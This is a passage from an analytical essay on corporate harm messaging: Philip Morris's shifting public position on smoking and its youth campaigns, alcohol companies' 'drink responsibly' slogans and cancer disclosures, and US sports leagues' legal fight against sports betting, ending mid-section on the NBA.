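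In October 1999 Philip Morris wrote on its new website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and other serious illnesses. The company did not say whether it agreed, though many readers took the statement as a confession. When a shareholder described the website as an admission, the company denied this in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission in February 2000. It did not say that it agreed with the consensus on disease and addiction until later that year, under criticism.

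Coding the October 1999 sentence as an acknowledgement would date the change several months too early. In a 2007 study of the company's website, Lissy Friedman found the later wording guarded too. According to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work on smoking and the industry, Friedman argued that this wording conceded little and left the company's defences in court open.

The timing also suggests that the company changed its position because of lawsuits. In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against Philip Morris and three other manufacturers, which agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years. In September 1999 the federal government sued the industry for decades of deception under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime. Philip Morris updated its website several weeks later. Elias and colleagues report that the company's lawyers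 then used the website in the case, arguing that a court could find Philip Morris liable only if it was likely to commit fraud again, and that this was unlikely because it now told smokers about the dangers. Executives also hoped that informed smokers would have weaker claims in future lawsuits.

Elias and colleagues conclude that public, regulatory and legal pressure drove the company's change in position. New evidence can't explain the timing, because the US surgeon general had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. Even after the admission, the company's scientists doubted that nicotine by itself was the main reason people smoked. In 2005, a group of them reported that nicotine alone might produce dependence in between 2% and 50% of its users. The archive that Elias and colleagues used is incomplete, partly because the company withheld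 papers as confidential legal advice. Those papers would probably be the most informative about a decision made for legal reasons.

### A new story for employees

Philip Morris began planning a change of image before the settlement. In 1995 its corporate affairs department started Project Sunrise, a plan to keep smoking and the company socially acceptable. In a 1996 memo, policy director Joshua Slavitt proposed working with "moderate" anti-smoking groups on laws to stop shops from selling cigarettes to minors. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the partnership, and if it refused, the company could question its motives. Slavitt expected the offer to divide the movement either way. The company's willingness to cooperate on youth smoking was thus partly a tactic against stricter measures such as smoking bans.

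*What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) uses 200 internal documents to trace how Philip Morris explained its new message to its employees. In the early 1990s, management told them about market share and victories in court. From 1999, it told them that the company had fallen "out of step" with society and would now listen. At a workshop, a presenter offered employees a philosophical basis for how a company could "manufacture and market a dangerous product in a responsible way".

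A survey after the first year found that managers and staff had not fully accepted the new approach. Some worried that successfully preventing youth smoking would put the company out of business. When the company showed employees a television advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than others, one asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" The company broadcast the advertisement largely unchanged.

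This resistance helps distinguish between the possible causes of the change in message. If staff views had changed first, through hiring and departures, employees should have welcomed the admission or even demanded it. Instead, senior managers changed the public position and then tried to persuade a workforce that had heard the opposite for decades. A 1979 employee manual had described smoking and health as an "open question".

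### The messages beside the sales

The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) gives the number of cigarettes that the major manufacturers sold in each year from 1963. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.)

| Year | Cigarettes sold (billions) | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 516.5 | R.J. Reynolds: science has not established a direct causal link with any disease |
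| 1971 | 547.2 | Philip Morris: cigarettes are not hazardous |
| 1981 | 636.5 (peak) | Denial continues |
| 1994 | 490.2 | Seven executives: nicotine is not addictive |
| 1998 | 458.6 | Philip Morris's chairman does not know if smoking kills |
| 1999 | 411.3 | Philip Morris reports a medical consensus |
| 2000 | 413.9 | Philip Morris agrees with the consensus |

The companies maintained their denial while cigarette sales grew by 23% between 1963 and 1981. Philip Morris abandoned it when sales were well below their peak. But sales had fallen for most of the 17 years in between, by 28% in total, and the companies' position had hardly changed. Falling sales alone were evidently not enough to end the denial. The number of cigarettes sold is also an imperfect measure of income, because manufacturers raised prices and could earn more from fewer packets.

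The lawsuits largely explain the steep 10.3% fall in sales in 1999, which might otherwise seem a more likely cause of the new message. Manufacturers had raised prices sharply after the settlement to pay for it. Because the lawsuits contributed to both the lower sales and the new message, a simple correlation between sales and candour would overstate revenue's effect.

The share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer had also risen, from 41% in January 1954 to 92% in September 1999, a month before Philip Morris changed its website. By then, denial can't have reassured many customers, so the admission cost Philip Morris much less in lost sales than it would have in 1954. Denial still damaged the company's credibility with juries and legislators.

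Differences between the companies are more informative than the national trend. Liggett, by far the smallest of the main manufacturers, conceded in March 1997 that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, as part of a settlement with 22 states. It had the least revenue to protect and could not easily afford to keep fighting in court. Philip Morris, which had the most revenue, conceded next. R.J. Reynolds, its largest American competitor, was still comparing nicotine to caffeine and chocolate after that. The order is better explained by what each company had to gain from conceding than by its size. Liggett gained a settlement it could afford, and Philip Morris gained a defence against the racketeering suit.

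The companies remained eager to sell cigarettes after the admission. According to the FTC, the major manufacturers' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, most of it on price discounts. Many smokers did not notice that the companies had changed their position. In a 2001 national poll, nearly 60% of smokers agreed that cigarette companies still did not believe that smoking can cause cancer.

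### Advertisements against youth smoking

Philip Morris offered its work on youth smoking as the main proof that it had changed. In April 1998 it created a youth smoking prevention department and put Carolyn Levy, until then a senior vice president of marketing, in charge. The company broadcast advertisements to teenagers with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke" and ran other advertisements urging parents to talk to their children.

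In a 2002 paper, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared Philip Morris's teenage campaign with "truth", a campaign that attacked the tobacco industry's conduct. They used two national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and one ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements were more likely to hold anti-tobacco attitudes. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally were not, and they were also more open to smoking.

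This result has two weaknesses. Some of the authors worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth". The surveys relied on teenagers to remember what they had seen, and those already curious about smoking may pay more attention to any advertisement about it.

Melanie Wakefield and colleagues avoided the problem of memory in a 2006 study. They took television ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how often the average teenager in each market would have seen the companies' advertisements. They then matched these figures with school surveys of 103,172 pupils from 1999 to 2002, and controlled for tobacco policies and for other anti-smoking advertising. The advertisements aimed at teenagers had little relation to what pupils thought or did. Those aimed at parents seemed to do harm. Among pupils in grades 10 and 12 (roughly ages 15 to 18), each additional viewing in the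 previous four months went with the following changes:

| Outcome | Change in odds per additional viewing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sees smoking as harmful | −7% | −12% to −2% |
| Approves of smoking | +11% | +3% to +20% |
| Intends to smoke in future | +12% | +4% to +21% |
| Smoked in the past 30 days | +12% | +4% to +19% |

One possible explanation is that older teenagers resent being told that their parents should steer them. The study can't establish this, and because it wasn't an experiment, unmeasured differences between the markets may explain part of the result. Still, the study makes a substantial benefit unlikely. The advertisements aimed at parents also placed responsibility for preventing youth smoking on the family, although the companies decided how to price and promote cigarettes.

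Philip Morris had other options, including ideas from its own employees, whom it invited to suggest ways of reducing youth smoking. It offered $250 and a plaque for each idea it used. McDaniel and Malone found that the company received between 180 and 240 suggestions from 1999 to 2002 and rewarded three. One was to sponsor a television documentary about raising resilient children, and the other two were to promote existing prevention materials. The rejected ideas included policy changes that public health groups were also proposing. The company set most of the rejected suggestions aside as "currently out of scope", and McDaniel and Malone could not determine why.

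According to the FTC, the major cigarette manufacturers' spending on advertisements to reduce youth smoking peaked at $74.2 million in 2002, about 0.6% of what they spent on advertising and promoting cigarettes that year. By 2020 it had fallen to $1.1 million. This decline is what one would expect if the campaign's main purpose was to get the companies through their legal crisis. It does not prove that they stopped caring once the crisis had passed, because youth smoking had also become much rarer and the figures leave out donations to other organisations.

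### The racketeering ruling

In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the federal government's case that Philip Morris and other manufacturers had broken the racketeering law. She found that they had deceived the public for decades about disease, addiction, light cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their control of nicotine levels. She also rejected the argument that the companies' new openness made further deception unlikely. An appeals court had already ruled out making them surrender past profits, so her main remedies concerned their public statements. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on all five subjects.

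The companies contested the wording of the statements for eleven years. In 2015 they persuaded an appeals court to remove an introduction stating that they had deliberately deceived the public, because the law allowed the judge to prevent future fraud but not to punish past fraud. The statements began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017. One of them read, "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day."

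No large cigarette company had volunteered anything as blunt as the corrective statements, which roughly show how far the voluntary admissions fell short. Philip Morris had named diseases and cited a consensus on its website. The court ordered it to give a figure for deaths and acknowledge that it had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction.

### The states that needed Philip Morris

The 1998 settlement gave the states a financial interest in the companies they had sued. The annual payments depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies ship, so a state receives less when smoking declines. Some states also borrowed against future payments by selling bonds.

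This interest became visible in March 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. It said it could not afford the bond, might have to file for bankruptcy, and might miss a settlement payment of about $2.6 billion due to the states in April. More than thirty state attorneys general then supported the company's request for a smaller bond. The judge reduced it to roughly $6.8 billion, and in 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court overturned the verdict.

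Several years after their offices had accused Philip Morris of defrauding the public, the attorneys general asked a court to protect the company's finances. They had a respectable argument, since a bankruptcy could have cut off money that the states had already budgeted, and a company should be able to appeal without first being ruined. Revenue had changed their stance towards the company, but they still held the same view of the harm from smoking and did not defend the marketing of light cigarettes.

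### Philip Morris International and "smoke-free"

In 2008 Altria, the renamed parent company of Philip Morris, separated from its international business, Philip Morris International (PMI). Altria kept the American cigarette trade, while PMI sold Marlboro abroad. PMI now says it wants to replace cigarettes with products that don't burn tobacco. Its main ones are IQOS, which heats tobacco, and ZYN, a nicotine pouch placed under the lip. In 2017 it announced a $1 billion foundation to promote the change.

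The new products reverse a cigarette company's incentive to play down the dangers of smoke. For most of its history, such a company could only lose customers by stressing those dangers. A company that also sells IQOS can win some of them back, so a frank warning about smoke becomes part of the sales pitch. Admitting that nicotine is addictive also supports the pitch, because if many smokers will never quit, they need another source of nicotine, which PMI sells.

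PMI argues that more than a billion people smoke, that many of them will not stop, and that these smokers would be better off switching to smoke-free products. This argument has some independent support. In 2001 the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, conditionally endorsed reducing harm through safer tobacco products. On 30 June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised 20 varieties of ZYN as modified-risk products, which allows PMI to market them with an approved claim about lower risk than cigarettes. PMI cites this decision in its third-quarter report as evidence of the science behind the products (Philip Morris International, 2026).

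Critics reply that a company sincerely trying to end smoking would stop selling cigarettes, or at least stop undermining the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control. Elias and colleagues add that, according to the company's own files, its scientists had concluded by 2005 that price, smoking bans, advertising and being around other smokers all affect whether people smoke, and had attributed part of California's low smoking rate to such factors. Elias and colleagues argue that by presenting smoking as mainly a need for nicotine, PMI and Altria draw attention away from taxes and restrictions, which would cost them money, and towards profitable products.

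The objection is strongest against the claim that new products are enough. It doesn't show that they are useless, because a government can tax cigarettes heavily and still let smokers switch. PMI has also partly acknowledged the scientists' point. In 2016 one of its directors spoke of offering a variety of "smoking experiences" to suit different people, a concession that smokers want more than nicotine. The internal documents on addiction that Elias and colleagues found also end in 2006, before IQOS existed.

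Revenue is a more direct test of the campaign. In 2021 PMI set a goal of earning more than half of its net revenue from smoke-free products by 2025. In the third quarter of 2025 the share was 41%, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025). A year later it had fallen to 40.4%, or $4.6 billion of $11.4 billion, according to El Español's *Philip Morris reduce un 4,7% su beneficio trimestral* (2026). Revenue from cigarettes and other burned tobacco grew by 6.4%, faster than the 4.1% for smoke-free products.

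A single quarter can mislead, and Philip Morris International (PMI) attributes part of the quarter's slow growth to the timing of shipments to Japan. Over the first nine months of 2026, the smoke-free share was about 42%, and it exceeded half in more than 30 markets. The company shipped 158 billion cigarettes in the quarter, about as many as a year earlier, and charged more for them. Marlboro's share of the cigarette market reached a record. In one sentence to investors, PMI's chief executive, Jacek Olczak, cited both strong demand for the smoke-free brands and "the exceptional results of our combustible business."

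## Alcohol companies and "drink responsibly"

Alcohol companies could hardly deny that their product did harm, as cigarette companies did, because drunkenness was easy to see. The harm had helped bring about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. When the ban ended, the companies asked people to drink moderately, and they have said much the same since.

### Moderation after Prohibition

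In 1934 the Canadian distiller Seagram, whose whisky had been smuggled into the United States during Prohibition, launched an advertising campaign with the line "We who make whiskey say: drink moderately". According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Seagram*, the company wanted people to associate whisky with refinement rather than bootlegging. It had a reputation to repair, since Canadian police arrested four of the Bronfman brothers, whose family controlled Seagram, in a smuggling investigation that year. The case was dismissed the next year.

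The historian Lisa Jacobson argues in *Consumer Reeducation and Industry Rehabilitation* that Seagram left "moderation" vague enough to cover drinking that could easily become immoderate. Seagram also linked moderation to manliness, respectability and financial security, which made self-control look like the natural solution to the problems of drink. Moderation could also help sell the product. In a 1936 advertisement reproduced by the sociologist Lisa Wade, Seagram told drinkers that its whiskies, "used in moderation", offered "present pleasure without future penalty".

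Seagram's sales grew from about $70 million in 1936 to more than $438 million in 1948, but the company kept running advertisements that urged moderation. The Hagley Library's *Institutional and Family Advertising* (1988) lists a booklet of them covering 1934 to 1985. Some were quite frank. One from 1985, in Cape Breton's Magazine's *Advert* (1985), involves no car crash or fight and describes a retired man who has slipped "from moderate to heavy drinking", partly during ordinary evenings at home with his wife.

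The distillers had another reason to talk about problem drinking. Between 1959 and 1964, their public relations body, Licensed Beverage Industries, aimed to show that distilling was "a mature and responsible industry". It also wanted to prevent "misconceptions suggesting that liquor is the cause of alcoholism", according to a document quoted by Movendi International, a temperance organisation. If the cause lay in the alcoholic, the industry could support research and treatment without accepting limits on what it sold.

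### Who began "responsible drinking"

*Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* (Jones, Hall and Kypri, 2017) traces "responsible drinking" campaigns to American public health and education bodies in the early 1970s, which taught that a person could either not drink or drink responsibly. The distillers' trade body, DISCUS, began its own national "drink responsibly" campaign in 1976, in magazines and newspapers and on commuter trains.

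Distillers were promoting "responsible" drinking by the early 1970s. Time's *Alcoholism*, an article from that period, reports that Licensed Beverage Industries was spending $250,000 a year on advertisements for it, including one with the theme "Know when to say when". Health educators and distillers seem to have adopted the language at about the same time, the educators because they thought drinkers would ignore a call to abstain, and the distillers because it left people free to buy.

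Governments had a financial interest too. In 1974 Britain's Health Education Council ran a campaign in north-east England under the slogan "Everybody likes a drink. Nobody likes a drunk." About 90% of people surveyed had seen its television advertisements. Experts could not agree on what "drink in moderation" meant, and some wanted to control price and availability instead. The history *Everybody Likes a Drink. Nobody Likes a Drunk* recounts that health officials wanted to reduce drinking across the whole population, while the Treasury and the agriculture ministry resisted a policy that might lower tax revenue from alcohol. The government's 1981 discussion paper rejected higher duties and recommended more education about "drinking sensibly". Revenue was not the only reason, as there was also concern for the freedom of ordinary drinkers.

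US brewers promoted moderation most when business was poor. *A Critical Analysis of “Moderation” Advertising Sponsored by the Beer Industry* (DeJong, Atkin and Wallack, 1992) examined all 31 moderation advertisements that Anheuser-Busch, Coors and Miller had shown on television through 1991. Beer sales were flat or falling, and the polling firm Roper had warned the industry to tackle drunk driving or face severe regulation. Anheuser-Busch spent $15 million on its "Know When to Say When" campaign in 1990, about 3% of its advertising budget. This fits the model of self-regulation better than the claim about growing revenue, since the threat of regulation brought more messages.

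The messages became more like ordinary advertising. In the mid-1980s, Anheuser-Busch had athletes speak to the camera, as in a cheap public service announcement. By 1990 it ended these advertisements with beer brands instead of the company's name, and one reused scenes from a current Budweiser commercial. In one series, Coors devoted half of each 30-second advertisement to occasions when drinking was fine.

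### What the phrase leaves undefined

"Drink responsibly" does not specify an amount or a period of time, or identify anyone who should not drink. A man who has four beers at home every evening, never drives afterwards and is never late for work may believe that he drinks responsibly, although he drinks twice the daily limit that American dietary guidelines then set for men. DeJong and colleagues noted that the brewers' slogans also did not address pregnant women, people taking medicines or recovering alcoholics. In the one Anheuser-Busch advertisement that tried to explain when to stop drinking, a comedian known for muddling his words suggested that drinkers who started to talk like him were no longer in control, but by then they would have been unfit to drive for some time.

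Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014), in *Defining strategies for promoting product through 'drink responsibly' messages in magazine ads*, examined all 1,795 advertisements for beer, spirits and alcopops in national American newsstand magazines from 2008 to 2010. No federal rule or industry code required a responsibility message, yet 1,555 of the advertisements (87%) had one. None of the messages defined responsible drinking or recommended abstinence. Smith and colleagues judged that 174 of the 197 different messages (88%) promoted the product.

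The 88% figure sounds worse than it is because one of the five kinds of promotion was using the product's name, so an advertiser that asked people to enjoy its brand responsibly could count as promoting it. The lack of any definition is the stronger finding, since it depends much less on the coders' judgement. In *They Say Drink Responsibly But What Does It Mean* (2014), the distillers' council defended the messages as "a reminder to consumers to drink in moderation", but a reminder only helps people who already know what moderation is. *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* reports that alcohol companies in Uganda went further and wrote on social media that drinking responsibly was "largely a subjective matter".

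Public bodies are often vague as well. *Alcohol harm reduction advertisements* (Dunstone, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 110 English-language advertisements not funded by the industry, excluding those mainly about drink-driving or pregnancy. Only 10% mentioned guidelines for low-risk drinking, and only 10% were mainly about long-term harms such as cancer. A third asked people to behave responsibly or not get drunk. Vagueness alone is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive. Some of it probably arises because a guideline is hard to fit into a short advertisement that people will watch.

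### How people read the slogans

Jones and colleagues asked Australians what such messages meant to them. They first showed six slogans to 180 people in shopping districts in Melbourne and Newcastle. For "Drink Smart", 24% mentioned moderation, 23% thinking about what one drinks, 17% knowing one's limits and 17% not getting drunk. People agreed more about "Know when to say when", a slogan from a government campaign, which 60% said meant knowing one's limits.

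The results for "drink properly" attracted more attention. DrinkWise, which the Australian alcohol industry funds, used the slogan in a campaign featuring a suave cartoon character. From a list of possible meanings, 52% of people chose knowing your limits, but 24% chose looking cool and only 16% chose staying sober. The list may have prompted some of these answers. When people answered in their own words, 8% took the slogan as a call to drink more.

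The researchers then showed four video advertisements to 480 people online and asked for the main message of each. They concluded that people clearly understood the government's advertisement as a warning and found the industry's ambiguous. Their figures support this less firmly for DrinkWise's "How to drink properly" than the conclusion suggests:

| Main message, in viewers' own words | DrinkWise | Government |
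|---|---|---|
| Know when to stop | 46% | 52% |
| Drink in moderation | 30% | 13% |
| Don't get drunk | 13% | 21% |
| Think about the outcomes | 7% | 19% |
| Be classy | 4% | 0% |
| Drink more | 3% | Under 1% |

Most viewers of either advertisement understood that they should limit their drinking. The clearest difference is that more viewers of the government's version thought about what drinking might lead to. Budweiser's advertisement, in which a dog waits for an owner who has gone out drinking, was more confusing, with 36% of viewers thinking it was about drink-driving and 28% thinking it was about friendship or pets. Another DrinkWise advertisement, on how children copy their parents' drinking, had the largest share of viewers (40%) who expected it to change their behaviour. However, people are poor judges of such effects, and the study did not measure how much anyone drank.

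By this time, American distillers, Anheuser-Busch and an Australian state government had all used "Know when to say when". DeJong and colleagues criticised the slogan because it left each drinker to decide when to stop, yet 25 years later it was the clearest of the Australian study's slogans about adults' own drinking. The criticism and the result can both be right, because people agree that the slogan tells them to know their limits, but one person's limit may be two drinks and another's eight. "Drink responsibly" has the same weakness. In a British experiment, *Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults*, many participants thought it meant drinking within unspecified personal limits.

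### What moderation would cost the industry

If everybody drank moderately, the alcohol industry would lose much of its income. Aveek Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the loss in a 2018 paper, *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* They defined moderate drinking as staying within the British government's guideline of 14 units a week, or about six pints of ordinary beer. The quarter of the population who drank more than this provided 68% of alcohol revenue. If they had all cut down to the guideline, revenue would have fallen by 38%, or about £13 billion.

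The two percentages are easy to confuse, but the rest of the sum can be worked out from them:

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All alcohol revenue | £13 billion ÷ 0.38 | £34 billion |
| Revenue from people above the guideline | 68% of £34 billion | £23 billion |
| Revenue lost if they cut down to 14 units | 38% of £34 billion | £13 billion |
| What they would still spend | £23 billion − £13 billion | £10 billion |

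The right figure for revenue that depends on harmful drinking is 38%, because the 68% includes drinks that heavy drinkers would still buy if they followed the guideline. Even 38% is approximate, because it counts every unit above the guideline as harmful and every unit below it as harmless. Bhattacharya also worked for the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which gets its funding from a charity with roots in the temperance movement. But it is hard to dispute that a minority of customers buys most of the alcohol, a pattern common to many markets.

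A campaign that removed a tenth of the drinking above the guideline would cost the industry about £1.3 billion a year, and one that removed half would cost about £6.5 billion. Companies could recover some of this by raising prices or selling more alcohol-free drinks, but Bhattacharya and colleagues calculated that the price of a pint in a pub would have to rise by £2.64 to make up for the whole loss. A company can therefore afford a moderation campaign as long as it doesn't reduce drinking much. Campaigns can end up ineffective without anybody designing them to fail, because managers only have to keep the ones that don't hurt sales and lose interest in the others.

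### The case for the industry's campaigns

The same estimate supports the industry's defence that it wants moderate customers. People who drank within the guideline provided 32% of revenue, and about 62% of revenue would remain if everybody followed it. A distiller could run a large, profitable business in a country without heavy drinkers, which is not true of a cigarette company in a country without smokers.

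The industry can also reach more people than most health departments. AB InBev, Budweiser's current owner, claims to have invested more than $300 million in education about responsible drinking, according to *The illusion of righteousness*. DeJong and colleagues disliked most of the advertisements they reviewed, but thought such spending had great potential for spreading useful health messages. They praised parts of a new Bud Dry advertisement that showed no beer and reminded viewers that the police were enforcing the law more strictly.

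The industry's best work has been on drunk driving. In 1978 DISCUS and the US Department of Transportation distributed millions of wallet cards that explained blood alcohol concentrations, a far more specific message than "drink responsibly". They jointly sponsored "Friends Don't Let Friends Drive Drunk" from 1982. In 1994 DISCUS wrote a model law against drunk driving, and it reports that most states have adopted provisions from it. In 2001 it joined Mothers Against Drunk Driving in supporting a legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol, although Congress had voted the previous autumn to withhold highway funds from states that did not adopt that limit.

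American deaths from drunk driving have fallen by 36% since 1991, a figure the industry cites in Distillery Trail, a trade publication. Stricter laws, better policing and safer cars all contributed, so we can't tell from the trend how much the campaigns achieved, though it would be unreasonable to assume they achieved nothing.

Alcohol companies can help prevent drink-driving without selling less, unlike most other harms of alcohol. Somebody who takes a taxi home can drink as much as before, and a group with a designated driver may drink more. Distillers have been much less welcoming to measures that reduce drinking itself. DISCUS counts 461 of 489 threatened tax increases on spirits since 2001 as defeated, on the same timeline that records its work on drink-driving.

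### Cancer

People who drink can take a taxi to avoid driving drunk, but no similar precaution protects them from the cancer risk of alcohol. That risk rises with how much a person drinks, and for some cancers, including breast cancer, it begins to rise below the usual limits for moderate drinking. A company that explained this clearly would give even its moderate customers a reason to drink less.

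In *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer* (2018), Mark Petticrew and colleagues examined what industry-funded bodies around the world told the public in late 2016. These included "social aspects" organisations like DrinkWise, which companies set up to promote responsible drinking. The researchers found some misrepresentation of the cancer risk in 24 of 26 cases. Some organisations denied the link or left it out. Others implied that only heavy drinking mattered, or listed so many other causes of cancer that alcohol's effect was hard to see. The misrepresentation most often concerned breast and bowel cancer.

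The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which large alcohol producers fund, rejected the conclusions and stood by the information it had published. Petticrew and colleagues' method is open to some dispute, because deciding whether a true statement about other risk factors is a distraction takes judgement. Identifying an outright denial takes much less. The study also covers inaccurate statements about cancer, whereas Dunstone and colleagues' count of public advertisements could show only a failure to mention it.

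The industry has also opposed cancer warnings issued by others. In late 2017, researchers and the government of Yukon, in northern Canada, began labeling bottles with a warning that alcohol can cause cancer. The trial stopped within weeks after industry bodies objected and raised the possibility of legal action. It later resumed without the cancer label but kept the labels about drinking guidelines and standard drinks.

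American alcohol labels have carried a warning since the Alcoholic Beverage Labeling Act of 1988. According to the CDC, the warning covers drinking during pregnancy and while driving or operating machinery. In January 2025 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for it to include cancer, which would require an act of Congress. In his advisory, he attributed about 100,000 cancer cases and 20,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States to alcohol. He also reported that about 17 of every 100 women who have less than one drink a week will develop an alcohol-related cancer during their lives, compared with 19 of those who have one drink a day and 22 of those who have two.

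DISCUS answered that the existing label had long informed consumers about potential risks. It pointed to a December 2024 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that moderate drinkers had a lower overall death rate than people who never drank. The same review found a higher risk of breast cancer among moderate drinkers, so it did not count against a cancer label. The review was a serious source, and its mortality finding matters to a person deciding whether to drink. But moderate drinkers also tend to be richer and healthier than abstainers in other ways, and statistical adjustments may not remove the whole difference.

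It is less certain whether a new label would change how much people drink. Giesbrecht, Reisdorfer and Rios (2022), in *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, reviewed 122 studies and concluded that large labels with pictures and specific health messages were the most promising. They expected very little from "please drink responsibly". Ireland passed rules, due to take effect in May 2026, for labels that link alcohol to fatal cancers. In July 2025, after producers lobbied against the rules and with American tariffs threatening exports, the government postponed them to 2028.

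American policy also moved in the industry's direction. Trade groups strongly opposed a second federal review, which had found that health risks begin at low levels of drinking, and the government withdrew it in September 2025. The new dietary guidelines of January 2026 advised Americans to "consume less alcohol for better overall health" without mentioning cancer in that advice. They also dropped the official limits of one drink a day for women and two for men, which critics had for decades asked advertisers to print next to "drink responsibly". Trade groups welcomed the guidelines as support for moderation.

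## American sports leagues against legal betting, 1992 to 2018

Unlike alcohol companies, which have always sold the product whose misuse they warn about, the American sports leagues took no share of the revenue from legal betting when they persuaded Congress to restrict it in 1992. They defended the restriction in court until they lost in 2018, although two of them had changed their public position years earlier.

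### The 1992 law

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA) barred most states from licensing or authorising sports betting, and barred private businesses from running it under a state's authority. Nevada, which had allowed bets on single games since 1949, could continue, and Delaware, Oregon and Montana could keep the limited sports lotteries they had offered before. New Jersey had a year to license betting in Atlantic City but did not do so, according to the Third Circuit Court of Appeals' ruling in *National Collegiate Athletic Ass'n v. Governor of New Jersey* (2013). The leagues could sue a state that passed a law PASPA prohibited, but the act did not make it a crime to place a bet.

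The leagues were the main force behind the bill. According to *Betting Bill Hard to Understand*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from the time, the public was not demanding a ban, and state lottery boards opposed it. Paul Tagliabue, the commissioner of the National Football League, told Congress that legal betting "would change forever -- and for the worse -- what our games stand for". Gary Bettman, who later ran the National Hockey League, also lobbied for the bill, according to *We Can Handle It* (Spitz and Terry, 2020).

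The Senate committee that backed the bill worried mostly about public confidence in sport. It predicted that fans would suspect a fix whenever their team failed to beat the "point spread", the margin, set by bookmakers, by which a favourite must win for bets on it to pay out. Harm to bettors was a lesser concern, but the committee did write of "moral erosion" and warn that new gamblers would move on to higher stakes.

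### Under oath in New Jersey

In 2009 Delaware tried to expand its sports lottery. Roger Goodell, Tagliabue's successor at the NFL, wrote to the governor that a bigger lottery would endanger the league's integrity and be "contrary to the public good", according to Front Office Sports' *The NFL’s Long Road to Las Vegas Harmony*. The leagues sued, and the Third Circuit limited Delaware to bets that combined several NFL games.

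The leagues faced a harder opponent in New Jersey, where about two-thirds of voters approved sports betting in a 2011 referendum and the state passed a law to license it. In August 2012 the NFL, the NHL, Major League Baseball (MLB), the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sport, sued together. They alleged in their complaint, quoted by Rodenberg (2012), that betting would irreparably harm sport "by fostering suspicion" about play.

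Three days later, the heads of all five organisations filed declarations, which Sports Illustrated's *Hedging Their Bets* (2014) describes as similar and forceful. Goodell cited the threat to the "goodwill and integrity of NFL football" and to the loyalty between fans and teams. Mark Emmert of the NCAA warned that ordinary incidents in a game would "fuel speculation, distrust, and accusations of point-shaving or game-fixing". (Point-shaving means deliberately winning by less than the spread.)

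New Jersey's lawyers questioned the five men that autumn. Bud Selig, the commissioner of baseball, called gambling on sport "evil" and said it "creates doubt and destroys your sport", according to Legal Sports Report's *Here Are The Top Ten Quotes*. David Stern of the NBA complained that New Jersey was only interested in "making a buck or two", according to Porter's *NBA's Stern scolds Christie on sports bet effort*. Bettman said betting was "inconsistent" with the atmosphere he wanted at hockey games and that nobody needed a study to see this.

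Other answers were less confident. Goodell could not recall any NFL game fixed because of gambling. When a lawyer asked Emmert whether a match-fixer would rather bet in an unregulated market than a legal one, he said, "I have no idea."

### What the leagues condemned

In their statements about integrity, the commissioners claimed that legal betting leads to more fixed games and that it makes fans suspect fixing whether or not any occurs, so that a dropped catch looks like the result of a bribe. Goodell's answer weakens the first claim but not the second. He argued, however, that the NFL's strict gambling rules existed to prevent fixing, and if those rules worked, there would be few cases to remember.

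The Third Circuit accepted both claims when it ruled for the leagues in 2013. Surveys in the case showed that many fans opposed more legal betting and that some would spend less on a league that put a team in Las Vegas. The court also reasoned that licensed betting would increase total betting, as New Jersey's own expert had said, and therefore the incentive to fix games. New Jersey pointed out that the leagues already played in Canada and England, where sports betting was legal, and made money from fantasy sports. The judges replied that something can both injure and benefit a plaintiff.

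The leagues said very little in these declarations about debt, addiction or other harm to bettors. This is partly because they had to show that New Jersey's law would injure them in order to sue, and a fan's gambling losses do not injure the NFL. Court papers are therefore poor evidence of how much the commissioners cared about bettors. But Goodell's 2009 letter, which was not a court paper, also put the integrity of the league before the public good.

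Some league officials had heard the case for regulated betting long before the New Jersey lawsuit. A gambling executive told Front Office Sports that Las Vegas bookmakers held a private meeting with the NFL and other leagues around 2004 and explained how they watched for suspicious bets. In 2009 NBA commissioner David Stern told Sports Illustrated that regulated betting across the country "may be a huge opportunity", but three years later he filed a declaration against it in the New Jersey case.

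These fragments suggest that the leagues' private views were more mixed than their public ones. A fuller comparison, like the one the tobacco archive allows, is not possible because both sides in the New Jersey case asked the court to keep much of the testimony secret. The leagues also asked the court to seal their surveys about gambling. The NBA argued that publication would help its competitors, and the NCAA argued that publication could damage its reputation.

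### The NBA breaks ranks

By 2014 the leagues had begun to receive money from businesses close to betting. Much of it came from daily fantasy sports, in which people pay an entry fee, choose a line-up of real players and win cash if those players do well that day. MLB signed a partnership with the fantasy company DraftKings a year after dismissing fantasy games as "a flip of the coin". The NFL had lifted its ban on some casino advertising in 2012. The New Jersey Devils hockey team and the Philadelphia 76ers basketball team took sponsorship from an online poker site whose owner also ran a large sports book.

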